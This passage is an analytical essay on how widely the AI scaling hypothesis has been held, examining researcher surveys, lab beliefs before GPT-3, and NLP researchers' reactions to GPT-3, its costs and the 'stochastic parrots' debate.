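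In November, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

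These results are a serious problem for the view that benchmark scores show AI can replace a skilled employee. They do less to support Marcus's explanation. Settling for a first attempt is a failure of judgment or effort, and it isn't obvious that a symbolic reasoner would fix it. It could equally come from training that rewards answers a program can mark and gives little practice at deciding what is worth saying. If so, the remedy might be a better reward rather than a different architecture. Epoch's standard for its staff is also high. Two Claude models fell short of it at analyzing a data center but reached the level of a contractor, which is still useful work.

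Results on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, are similarly mixed. Human evaluators compare an AI's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI completed 2.5 percent of the projects when the test came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8 percent, which still leaves about five in six undone. The newer models also had better supporting software, so the improvement can't all be credited to the models, let alone to their size.

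### What AI researchers expected in 2025

The AAAI panel's report, published in March 2025, is often cited as evidence that experts have rejected scaling. In its survey, 76 percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence.

The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19 percent in corporate research, and roughly a fifth of all respondents were students. A little over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, while 31 percent answered those on robots and other embodied AI. The 76 percent is therefore probably a share of the people who chose to answer about general intelligence, who may differ from the rest.

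The question's wording matters even more than the sample. It was about "current AI approaches", which by early 2025 included human feedback, images, tools and the first reasoning models, so a respondent who answered "unlikely" was doubting scale together with most of these additions. The question was also about reaching general intelligence, so someone could expect enormous gains from scale and still answer "unlikely". The Decoder reported that the panel pointed to weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning and memory for past events, which a larger model might or might not overcome.

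A less famous question in the AAAI survey is closer to Marcus's claim. It asked what minimum share of a system's techniques would have to be symbolic for human-level reasoning, and 61.8 percent of respondents said half or more. That is surprisingly high for a community that was mostly using neural networks by then. However, it is unclear what half of a system's techniques means. The Riemann proof might qualify if the share is measured by lines of hand-written mathematics, but almost certainly not if it is measured by computation. Only 23.7 percent of those who answered the reasoning questions thought that a process has to use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning.

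### Separating scale from the additions

Surveys can't settle which cause deserves the credit, but an experiment could go some way. It would need at least four models that differ only in size and in whether they have the additions, all taking the same tests. Here is an example with invented scores:

| | Without additions | With additions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10 | 25 |
| Large model | 20 | 80 |

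Scale alone adds 10 points and the additions alone add 15. Together they add 70, which leaves 45 points that neither produces without the other:

(80 − 20) − (25 − 10) = 45

If real systems are like this, the credit for those 45 points can't be divided between scale and the additions, because the effect of each depends on the other. Both camps would be partly right, but the strong version of the scaling hypothesis would still be hard to defend, since the large model without additions scored only 20.

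Researchers have filled in parts of such a table. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI used human feedback to train models of three sizes to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The additions made an impressive difference, but the comparison measured whether people liked the answers, and a model can become much more helpful without learning anything new about the world. In 2021, a Google team had found that training on instructions helped only its larger models with unfamiliar kinds of task. Those with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters improved, while those with 8 billion or fewer got worse.

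DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are the same size and differ mainly in R1's further training. When Sinha and colleagues tested both on keeping running totals, R1 did far better, and the gain didn't come from a larger model. But the comparison covers only one size of model, so it can't show how much R1's performance depended on starting from a network that large.

Testing whether scale alone is sufficient would take a stricter experiment. A developer would add up all the computation behind a current system, including its reinforcement learning, and spend the same amount on next-word prediction alone. If the resulting model came close to the current system's performance when given a few examples in its prompt, the additions would seem useful but unnecessary. To test Marcus's claim about proof checkers, the developer could give one model the same unsolved problems with and without access to Lean, and train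 a second model without any feedback from Lean. Both experiments would be expensive at full size, but smaller versions would still be informative. Outsiders can't determine the answer for OpenAI's October results because the company has not said how it trained the model or how often the model failed.

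## How widely the scaling hypothesis was held before GPT-3

Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers about the scaling hypothesis before GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. The evidence consists of recollections, public statements, the models that companies built, and surveys that came later or asked about something else. The answer also depends on which of four claims one has in mind, each stronger than the one before:

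1. Larger models score better on tests.
2. A model's loss falls predictably as its scale increases.
3. New abilities appear as models grow, without new methods.
4. Scale is enough for general intelligence.

By early 2020, most people who worked on language models seem to have accepted that larger ones scored better. Very few thought that scale would be enough for general intelligence. There is less evidence about how widely the two claims in between were held.

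### Bigger models, better scores

Many academics expected little from the transformer when it came out in 2017. Thomas McCoy, who later helped design the HANS test, told Quanta Magazine that his research team considered studying transformers that summer but decided they were "clearly just a flash in the pan". Ellie Pavlick remembers that the main reaction to Google's presentation was "This is all just hacks." Ray Mooney was unimpressed when his reading group in Texas discussed the paper, though his student Nazneen Rajani thought it might be a turning point. These memories are of a new design that nobody had yet made very large, so they don't show what people thought of scale.

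After BERT, the benefits of larger models became easy to see. Sam Bowman noticed them in the leaderboard results he was checking. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, recalled that progress became "a scaling game", in which a bigger model could get a top score on any benchmark researchers came up with. He told Quanta Magazine that he didn't find this "inherently interesting".

Other academics have expressed the same attitude. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. Several described scaling as "a reliable recipe" or as easy for anyone with the hardware, and they tended to give such work low status. One called it "actually a bad way to achieve our goals", because somebody would still have to find an efficient method. A minority thought recent scaling was different because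 it had produced surprising new behavior, whereas earlier efforts had brought diminishing returns. The interviews took place well after GPT-3, but they suggest that an academic who ignored scaling in 2019 may have thought it too obvious to be worth a paper, rather than doubted that it would work.

Companies had more reason to care about benchmark scores. In the year before GPT-3, Nvidia trained Megatron-LM, with 8.3 billion parameters, and Google and Microsoft trained larger models, T5 and Turing-NLG.

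An email made public in an antitrust case against Google shows how Microsoft's leaders came to take scale seriously. In *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), chief technology officer Kevin Scott told Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain interested him because of "the scale of their ambition". According to Quartz, he had at first been "highly dismissive" of their efforts, but changed his mind when Microsoft could not easily replicate their work. The newsletter Tech News reports that Microsoft's engineers had needed six months to reproduce and train BERT because "our infrastructure wasn't up to the task". Scott judged the company to be "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale" (Business Insider, 2024). Nadella forwarded the email to Microsoft's finance chief, and the company invested $1 billion in OpenAI that summer.

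The email is good evidence because Scott didn't write it for the public. But he was concerned that Google had better computing infrastructure and products, such as automatic completion in Gmail. An executive could want larger models for those reasons without having an opinion about general intelligence.

### Whether the gains would continue

Fewer people knew that the gains followed power laws. Baidu's team had published its power laws in 2017, but the paper by Kaplan and colleagues came out only four months before GPT-3. Even someone who knew the research could doubt that the trend would last. Branwen expected it to flatten, partly because of the results of T5, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG. He was unusually sympathetic to the scaling hypothesis, so other people's doubts were probably stronger.

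Skeptics often spoke of diminishing returns. In December 2017, François Chollet of Google wrote that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech, a remark that Marcus placed at the head of his critique *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. Diminishing returns are compatible with the power laws, under which the loss falls predictably but by less with each doubling of the data. If each doubling cuts the loss by 4.4 percent, as Baidu found for language models, and the loss starts at 100, the first doubling lowers it by 4.4 points. The twentieth lowers it by only 1.9 points and requires about half a million times as much additional data.

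Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, objected mainly to the cost of scaling. He told Will Knight (2019) of Wired that the price of the top experiments was rising tenfold every year. An experiment might cost seven figures at the time, he said, but nobody could afford nine or ten, so "we're going to hit the wall". He added that not every area had reached the limit of scaling, which suggests he expected larger models to keep improving wherever somebody could pay for them. GPT-3 cost about $5 million, by an estimate that Branwen cites, which was within the range Pesenti thought affordable. But he was wrong that nobody could afford nine figures, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

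### New abilities without new methods

Bowman's recollections are the most direct evidence of what academics expected from further scaling. He told Quanta Magazine that the field's "background assumption" had been that getting transformers much beyond BERT would take new breakthroughs, but that he was coming to think scale was the main factor and would lead to "pretty powerful general systems". This is one person's memory of what others thought, and he was working at Anthropic by the time of the interview. But it fits what academics were publishing, such as the argument by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues against making language models even larger.

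Bowman also said that the industry researchers who did much of the early scaling work had never been close to academic NLP, whose members regarded them as outsiders. The two groups "weren't talking to each other that much". Many academics may therefore have rejected the scaling hypothesis without hearing the best arguments for it.

Some of those outsiders were much more confident. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes Ilya Sutskever saying in the summer of 2019 that, given enough computation and data, such a system "will do amazing things". It also quotes Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, saying of the company's program for playing the video game Dota 2 that the team "kept waiting to hit a wall" and never seemed to hit one. Both men expected more scale to bring more ability, but in these remarks neither named an ability that a larger language model would gain.

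At DeepMind, Matthew Botvinick's group was surprised to find that some of its networks had learned how to learn new tasks, although nobody had designed them to. Botvinick concluded that any system with a memory would do this if researchers trained it by reward on a series of related tasks, and that "you can't avoid this happening". GPT-3 later showed a similar ability with few-shot prompting. However, Botvinick attributed the result to the variety of tasks and did not mention the size of the network.

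Branwen wrote that nobody in 2010 had foreseen models like GPT-3 except "a few diehard connectionists", meaning long-standing believers in neural networks. He named Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Shane Legg, Dario Amodei and Sutskever. Because the list was made afterward, it leaves out people who were just as confident about approaches that failed. Moravec's best-known forecast was about hardware. In 1998, he predicted that affordable computers with the power to rival a human would arrive in the 2020s. Someone could accept this and still doubt that a network would learn arithmetic from web pages.

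### What the laboratories believed

*The Scaling Hypothesis* describes what each major laboratory believed in 2020, but Branwen was an outsider. He prefaced his account with "As far as I can tell" and relied on what the laboratories had built, how they got their money, and what researchers wrote on Twitter. A few insiders' statements help check his account.

Branwen described OpenAI as a startup betting that the scaling hypothesis was true. It had less money than DeepMind and could not have beaten it by the same methods, so it had little to lose. In 2019, OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary to its nonprofit so that it could raise money for computing and salaries. The reorganization is better evidence of belief than a confident quotation, because restructuring a company takes more commitment than making a statement. But OpenAI's staff did not all expect text prediction to be enough, since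 some of them wrote in the GPT-3 paper that it was likely to hit limits. The bet Branwen described also included reinforcement learning on top of large networks.

He thought that Google Brain, Google's main AI research group, was "entirely too practical and short-term focused" for such a bet. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, partly confirmed this in an interview summarized in Becker's Hospital Review's *Google is developing AI to do more with ‘much less data’*. Dean said that much of AI's potential would come from larger and more efficient computer systems and from putting the past decade's research to practical use. He was answering Pesenti's warning about a wall, so Google's research leadership was not against scale. But as the headline indicates, he also wanted systems that needed much less data, and the strong scaling hypothesis gives no particular reason to look for those.

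Branwen attributed the weak scaling hypothesis to DeepMind. In his account, its researchers expected the necessary inventions to take another decade or two, and could be patient because Google was funding them. He inferred this partly from the laboratory's interest in neuroscience and from Agent57, a program that combined many techniques to play Atari games. That is a reasonable reading of DeepMind's projects, but the laboratory may not have had a single view, since Branwen listed Legg, one of its founders, among the early believers in scale.

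Branwen oversimplified when he dismissed Facebook's laboratory as uninterested. Fortune (2020) reports that LeCun set it up with the explicit goal of creating human-like intelligence, whereas Pesenti hated the term "artificial general intelligence". LeCun didn't expect to reach that goal through text, however, and Pesenti doubted both the goal and the budget. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP*, Pesenti also thought that current AI was closer to pattern matching than to "robust semantic understanding".

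Branwen's main evidence that other laboratories didn't believe in scale was that they had not copied GPT-3. By October 26, 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, nobody else had published a model bigger than Turing-NLG, let alone one as big as GPT-3. He counted only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so he excluded GShard, Google's 600-billion-parameter translation system. Microsoft had needed six months to reproduce BERT, so even a laboratory fully convinced by GPT-3 might have had nothing to publish by October.

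### Surveys that did not ask about scale

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI experts which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, in a survey they reposted online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Respondents could pick several. Cognitive science came first, with 47.9 percent. Neural networks got 39.6 percent, faster hardware 37.3 percent and large datasets 35.5 percent. More than a third chose each of these main ingredients of scale, but Müller and Bostrom did not ask whether they would be enough. Most respondents also answered before neural networks had become dominant.

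*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a much better-timed survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Most of the answers date from September and October 2019, and some from March 2020. The published questions cover dates, milestones and effects on society, but not scale.

In the survey's main sample of 296 researchers, the overall forecast was a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The corresponding date in a similar 2016 survey was 2058. Someone who believed in scale could easily have said 2060 if they were less optimistic about hardware than Branwen, who himself thought in 2020 that the computation for human-level text prediction might not become affordable until 2038.

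The milestone forecasts moved more. The 2019 group expected 13 of 18 milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. The date for an AI-written New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may be because of transformers. Their statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the milestone forecasts as a whole had really changed. They also found no correlation between a researcher's dates for the milestones and that researcher's date for human-level intelligence, which is consistent with researchers thinking that general intelligence needed something more than those particular abilities.

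### What NLP researchers believed in 2022

The best data on academic NLP come from two years after GPT-3. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) reports on the NLP Community Metasurvey, which Julian Michael, Bowman and their colleagues ran in May and June 2022. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, with no neutral option, and then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 had at least two recent publications at the field's main conferences. They made up about 5 percent of the 6,323 researchers who met that standard.

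| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Explicit linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems | 50% | 31–38% |
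| NLP should draw more on neighboring fields | 82% | 53% |

Researchers overestimated their colleagues' faith in scale by 30 percentage points, the largest error in the survey. One likely reason is that believers had been getting a lot of attention. The Decoder described that year's dispute over whether enlarging DeepMind's Gato, a single transformer that could handle many kinds of task, would lead to general intelligence. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, told Quanta Magazine that when he read the survey at a conference, he thought the people who expected scaling to produce general intelligence sounded "like nutcases" and brushed them off.

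An error this large in 2022 is also a reason to be cautious about Bowman's memory of the "background assumption" in 2019, since researchers could have misjudged their colleagues' opinions then too.

Half of the respondents denied that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary, and only 17 percent thought scale would be enough, so roughly a third or more must have thought that scale was insufficient and linguistic structure unnecessary. They might have been expecting better learning algorithms or other kinds of data. Similarly, 57 percent agreed that recent large models were significant steps toward artificial general intelligence, so around 40 percent or more saw them as real progress without believing that existing techniques would solve everything.

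Michael and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 between thinking that text-only models could understand language and thinking that scale would be enough. The strongest correlation between different parts of the survey, 0.43, was between thinking that the field focused too much on scale and thinking that private firms had too much influence. Some academics may therefore have objected to scale partly because they objected to the companies that could afford it. But none of these correlations is very strong, and the team warned against dividing people into two camps.

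### Reading the survey back to 2019

The scale statement was extreme, because one important problem that scale could not solve was reason enough to disagree. Someone who expected scale to solve nine out of ten would have counted as a skeptic. In other ways the statement was easier to agree with, because it allowed for any computation and data that might exist this century. "Existing techniques" had also come to include few-shot prompting and training on human feedback. Someone who agreed in 2022 was therefore not necessarily endorsing what a believer in pure next-word prediction would have claimed in 2019.

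The share of researchers who thought scale would be enough was probably below 17 percent in 2019. The 17 percent figure dates from the summer of 2022, after researchers had seen two years of results from GPT-3 and its successors. Most of those results favored scale and probably persuaded some researchers, though the bitter arguments of those years may have turned others against large models.

The sample also overrepresented Americans, who made up 58 percent of respondents but only 35 percent of the ACL's members, and underrepresented the Asia-Pacific region, which had 8 percent of respondents and 26 percent of members. More respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter than in any other way, and about three-quarters used Twitter to follow research or post about it. Michael and colleagues wrote that Twitter was probably one of the largest sources of bias.

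The imbalance by country matters because Americans were more optimistic about language models. Among US respondents, 61 percent thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31 percent in Europe. If Americans had made up 35 percent of the sample and everyone else had answered as the non-Americans did, the overall figure would have been roughly 45 percent instead of 51. Respondents who thought such a model could understand language were also more likely to believe in scale, so the 17 percent may also be a little high. The margin of error, about four points either way, matters less.

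The survey is good evidence that the strong hypothesis was a minority view in academic NLP, but it doesn't show how many people at OpenAI or Google held it. Seventy-three percent of respondents worked in academia, and every respondent had to have published at conferences that many of the people scaling models did not attend.

### Later surveys

No later survey seems to have repeated the question about scale. The closest is *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 303 researchers in several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. About 71 percent said that current systems based on language models were not intelligent, and about 60 percent said that future systems using similar technology would not be. Among computational linguists, 86 percent said this of current systems.

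Only about a third of respondents listed understanding among the things current systems lacked. Højer and colleagues see this as a change from the even split in 2022, but the two surveys are hard to compare. The earlier one made people choose a side on what a text-only model could ever do, while the later one asked them to tick boxes for what current systems lacked, and an empty box could mean that they weren't sure. Almost half left "embodiment" unticked even though ChatGPT has no body, so an empty box doesn't reliably show that someone thought current systems had the trait.

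Two other surveys measured views on general intelligence directly. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 27 percent of AI experts agreed that existing machine learning paradigms could produce it. AI safety researchers agreed much more, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale, while academics and engineers both averaged below 2.5. The AAAI survey of 2025 had similar results. Both surveys covered a much broader set of methods than existed in 2019, so they can't show whether belief in scale alone has grown.

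Experts were still divided in April 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). But the optimists' position in that review includes tools, document retrieval, written-out reasoning and gradual architecture improvements, so someone can now count as a believer in scaling while holding a much milder view than the strong hypothesis of 2020.

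## How NLP researchers reacted to GPT-3

OpenAI gave few people access to GPT-3 at first, so most NLP researchers could only read about it. The paper divided its readers. Several skeptics who later tried the model were much more impressed than its benchmark scores had led them to expect. Other critics accepted that it was capable but objected to its cost, the secrecy around it or its likely effects on people.

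### "GPT-3: a disappointing paper"

Branwen recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the GPT-3 paper appeared "to no fanfare and much scoffing", and that disappointment was the consensus. He took his phrase for that consensus from *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), written within days of the release. The blogger worked in NLP and was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, but complained that GPT-2 had already shown how powerful a bigger transformer could be, and that GPT-3 showed the same thing with larger numbers.

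The post also questioned how the examples in a prompt helped. On SuperGLUE, one example helped, but adding more made little further difference. For arithmetic, Brown and colleagues had put 50 solved sums in the prompt, and nostalgebraist asked what a model could learn from the fiftieth that it had not learned from the first 49. The model might have already learned addition from web text and needed only a hint that the task was addition. If it had instead worked out the rules from the examples, that would mean it had a general reasoning ability, which nostalgebraist doubted. A test with made-up arithmetic, in which the symbols had new meanings, could have distinguished between the two explanations.

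In the comments, nostalgebraist went through the paper's graphs of score against model size, task by task. On about ten tasks, including most of the reading comprehension tests, the curve was mostly flat by 175 billion parameters and still well below the scores of fine-tuned models. On three others, the results were too noisy to show a trend. The curves looked more promising for translation, filling in missing words and a few reasoning tests. Brown and colleagues had averaged 42 benchmarks into one rising curve, which they warned was not a rigorous measure. In nostalgebraist's view, the average hid these differences between tasks.

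A commenter, dxu, replied that a flat curve could mean either that transformers were unsuited to a task or that they needed to be bigger before they improved. Arithmetic scores had stayed mostly flat up to 6.7 billion parameters and then risen quickly. Nostalgebraist thought many of the other jumps dxu listed were noise. The arithmetic result shows that a flat stretch can end, but someone could use dxu's argument to explain away any flat curve, because a larger model might always do better.

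One of the flat curves was also misleading because it depended on the prompt as well as the model. GPT-3 had done no better than guessing on the SuperGLUE task about word senses, but another commenter reported that Matt Brockman had closed half the gap by rewording the prompt.

In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist argued that either GPT-3 could do far more than prompting revealed or its extra size had helped very little. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned BERT-large, which was 500 times smaller. The post compared the GPT-3 paper to a report that described a superintelligent alien only by its IQ score when drunk. An addendum cites a method from March 2021 that let smaller GPT models match BERTs of similar size on SuperGLUE, which suggests that ordinary prompting had not revealed everything such models could do.

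Nostalgebraist eventually withdrew some of the original criticism, including the remark that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable in 2020. The more important mistake was assuming that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, because spending a few days preparing labeled examples would give better results. Nostalgebraist was surprised when OpenAI decided to sell access to a model that people would use by prompting it.

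### Four reviews and a prize

Branwen's word "consensus" is probably too strong. Many comments under nostalgebraist's post disagreed with it, although they came from an online forum rather than from academic NLP. Better evidence comes from the four anonymous reviews of Brown and colleagues' 2020 paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

One reviewer of the GPT-3 paper called it "seminal", said the model's ability to do tasks without fine-tuning had been unforeseen, and recommended the paper for the best paper award. Another found the few-shot results impressive but not new, since GPT-2 had used the same method. A third wrote that either large transformers could reach a surprising level of reasoning by "crunching data" or the field's tests needed updating. The fourth found it "not that surprising" that so much extra computation improved the results and saw little scientific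 contribution, but considered the paper worth accepting.

The GPT-3 paper won one of three best paper awards at NeurIPS 2020, which had received 9,467 submissions, according to a press release from the conference. The awards committee called the finding "a very surprising result" that would probably have a substantial impact (NeurIPS, 2020). That summer, ACL had given its best paper award to a method for finding failures that accuracy scores conceal, and its theme award to Bender and Koller's octopus paper (ACL, 2020). Both ACL papers were written before GPT-3 came out, so the awards were not a judgment on it.

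### What changed when people used it

Branwen wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the GPT-3 paper and its graphs did not give a good feel for what working with the model was like. In an April 2025 oral history in Quanta Magazine, several researchers describe finding this out for themselves.

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, planned to give GPT-3 logic questions he expected it to fail, to show his research group that it had only memorized things. After trying repeatedly, he had to admit to the group that it was "definitely much more than a party trick". His account is more persuasive than an enthusiast's because he was looking for failures. But he doesn't say what he asked or how often GPT-3 was right, and Marcus and Davis found plenty of failures with other questions in August 2020.

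Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on the tasks that his recent doctoral students had written dissertations about. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and he describes the experience as a "career-existential crisis". Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, remembers GPT-3's commonsense knowledge as "about two-thirds good" and GPT-2's as close to useless. Nazneen Rajani found that GPT-3 answered no when asked whether women should be allowed to vote, but she was amazed that it could learn a completely new task from three or four lines of ordinary language.

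Callison-Burch and Rajani were responding to GPT-3's ability to perform tasks without researchers collecting data and building a system for each one, which the benchmarks did not measure. GPT-3 was 17 points behind the best fine-tuned system on SuperGLUE, but a researcher who had spent years doing that work would notice immediately that GPT-3 did not need it. This probably explains much of the difference between the cool response to the graphs and the shock of using the model.

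Some of the shock may have been misleading. Julian Michael told the magazine that GPT-3 affected people more viscerally than BERT because it produced language. He mentioned the ELIZA effect, named after a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in which people tend to see a mind behind a program that converses. He also thought GPT-3 had changed how research was done in practice more than BERT had, which the ELIZA effect can't explain.

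The interviewees were recalling events from nearly five years earlier, and ChatGPT's success in the meantime could easily have made their first encounter with GPT-3 seem more momentous. The magazine chose the 19 interviewees and edited their answers. Fifteen worked at American institutions, and several worked at AI companies. The author's newsletter, Curious For A Living, describes the history as the story of how language models "locusted their way" through NLP, and a writer with that story in mind might prefer dramatic accounts.

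Nobody in the published history remembers trying GPT-3 and finding it poor, although LeCun publicly dismissed it in October 2020. The testimony is therefore good evidence that some skeptics changed their minds after using the model, but not of how common this was. A reviewer and the prize committee both recorded the surprise in 2020, so it was not invented afterward. Gururaja and colleagues, who conducted their interviews closer to the events, also describe a field in disruptive change.

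### Energy and cost

Researchers were already objecting to the cost of large models before GPT-3, and their objections applied even if the model performed well. These researchers assumed that more computation brought better results, since otherwise nobody would be tempted to pay for it.

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, ran several models for up to a day each, measured the power they drew, and combined this with the training times that developers had reported:

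energy in kilowatt-hours = 1.58 × hours × watts / 1,000

pounds of CO₂ = 0.954 × energy

The factor 1.58 covers cooling and other data center overheads. The smaller BERT drew about 12,000 watts for 79 hours. With overheads included, that is roughly 1,500 kilowatt-hours and 1,440 pounds of CO₂, somewhat less than their figure for one passenger flying between New York and San Francisco.

The most striking figure in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) was 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. This was the estimate for an automated search through many possible transformer designs, not for training one large model. The search had improved a standard translation score by 0.1 points. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) later cut the estimate by a factor of 88, to about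 7,100 pounds, after examining how the search had actually run and on what hardware. Branwen came to regard such searches as a waste of computation compared with enlarging a standard model, so the figure was a poor argument against scale in particular.

Strubell and colleagues argued that the cost of computing made access to research unequal. A single training run of one of their own models cost at most $175 in rented computing, but developing the model took 4,789 runs, which cost between $103,000 and $350,000. They worried that researchers with good ideas and little money would have to work on something else, and they proposed that governments pay for a shared academic computing center.

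Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, used the name "Red AI" for research that buys better results with massive computation. They described its cost as

cost of a result ∝ E × D × H

where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of training examples and H is the number of experiments. Doubling all three makes a result eight times as expensive. In their sample of conference papers, 90 percent of those from ACL aimed at accuracy and only 10 percent argued for a new gain in efficiency. They wanted researchers to report the number of arithmetic operations behind each result, and conferences to value efficiency as well as accuracy. They did not want to stop work on large models, which they called valuable, and they acknowledged that the investment still paid off, though at a falling rate.

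OpenAI published the total computation used to train GPT-3, as Schwartz and colleagues had wanted, but withheld the figure for GPT-4. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria told Quanta Magazine that the barrier to entry had both fallen and risen, because people could now investigate a model by prompting it, without knowing its architecture in detail, but needed a great deal of computing to do so.

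### Whether testing a product is science

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers, and users paid to query it through an application programming interface (API). Sam Bowman told Quanta Magazine that for a while the field "really frowned upon" papers mainly about GPT-3. Critics called such work "API science". Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen considered making another benchmark but stopped seeing the point, because finding out whether GPT-3 could pass it would be "product testing for free".

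One worry, which later events justified, was that nobody could repeat the experiments. About three months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI withdrew its programming model Codex with three days' notice. *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023) estimates that this made at least 100 papers harder to reproduce. OpenAI told researchers to use its GPT-3.5 models instead, but AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* points out that the results would not be comparable. In April 2023 Rogers proposed a rule that reviewers should not require comparisons with any model that is not "open and reasonably reproducible" (quoted in Willison 2023).

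The rule is sensible for comparing methods, but Rogers's further argument that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied" goes too far. If someone claims that no language model can do arithmetic, a closed model that does it reliably is a counterexample. Outsiders can't tell why it succeeds, though, because they don't know whether the test questions were in its training data or how much of its ability came from its size.

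Ignoring GPT-3 also had a drawback, because researchers who considered the newest models unsuitable for science kept publishing results about older ones, a practice that Bowman criticized in 2021.

### Stochastic parrots

Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics at Google, saw colleagues respond to GPT-3 by wanting a bigger model of their own. By Emily Bender's account, Gebru asked her on Twitter whether she knew of any papers on the possible downsides of larger models, and they ended up writing one. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) acknowledged that larger models had improved on various tasks but questioned whether the field needed them. Bender and three co-authors submitted the paper in October 2020. Google objected to it, and Gebru left the company that December, which she described as a firing. Her departure made the paper famous before it was published.

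"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" repeated the cost and energy estimates and first argued that the people most exposed to climate change gain the least from English language models. Residents of the Maldives, for example, may lose their islands to the sea, but nobody was building comparable models for their language, Dhivehi.

Bender and colleagues also argued that a huge collection of text is not necessarily diverse. OpenAI had chosen GPT-2's training pages by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey, 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Another widely used collection excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, which probably removed many pages by gay and transgender people. Because nobody could properly check a collection too large to document, Bender and colleagues recommended collecting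 only as much text as a project could afford to document.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that researchers were wasting effort on large language models. About a quarter of the papers it sampled from major NLP conferences since 2018 cited BERT. It questioned whether beating successive benchmarks brought anyone closer to machines that understand language, and argued that researchers were neglecting other methods and most of the world's languages.

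"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its explanation of why fluent text is risky. It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning because they are used to text that a person wrote for a reason, so they may believe false or abusive text for which nobody is accountable. In one case the paper cites, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

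Most of these arguments would hold even if language models understood language. A model that understood its training data could still repeat the prejudices in it, and would be more dangerous if it wrote better propaganda. The claim that "no actual language understanding is taking place" rests on weaker evidence. Bender and colleagues supported it with the octopus argument and with experiments in which BERT had used shortcuts, but those experiments could not show what GPT-3 was doing. Including the claim made it easy for people who rejected it to ignore their other arguments.

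NLP researchers seem to have split roughly into two sides. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India told Quanta Magazine that she agreed with some of the paper's points but disliked the way the whole community "organized themselves for and against" it. She found the fighting so stressful that she left Twitter. Julie Kallini, then an undergraduate at Princeton, saw professors she admired on different sides and didn't know which to join. Liam Dugan felt that doctoral students had to choose a side because it determined how they approached almost any problem. A 2022 survey of the field showed that opinions were less neatly divided than this suggests, but researchers still felt pressure to choose when deciding what to work on.

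### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Branwen describes it as a somewhat improved version of the company's instruction-following model with a more convenient website, and admits he did not foresee its popularity. Anyone could now do what Potts and Callison-Burch had done in 2020. Callison-Burch said he was prepared for the shock because he had already experienced it with GPT-3.

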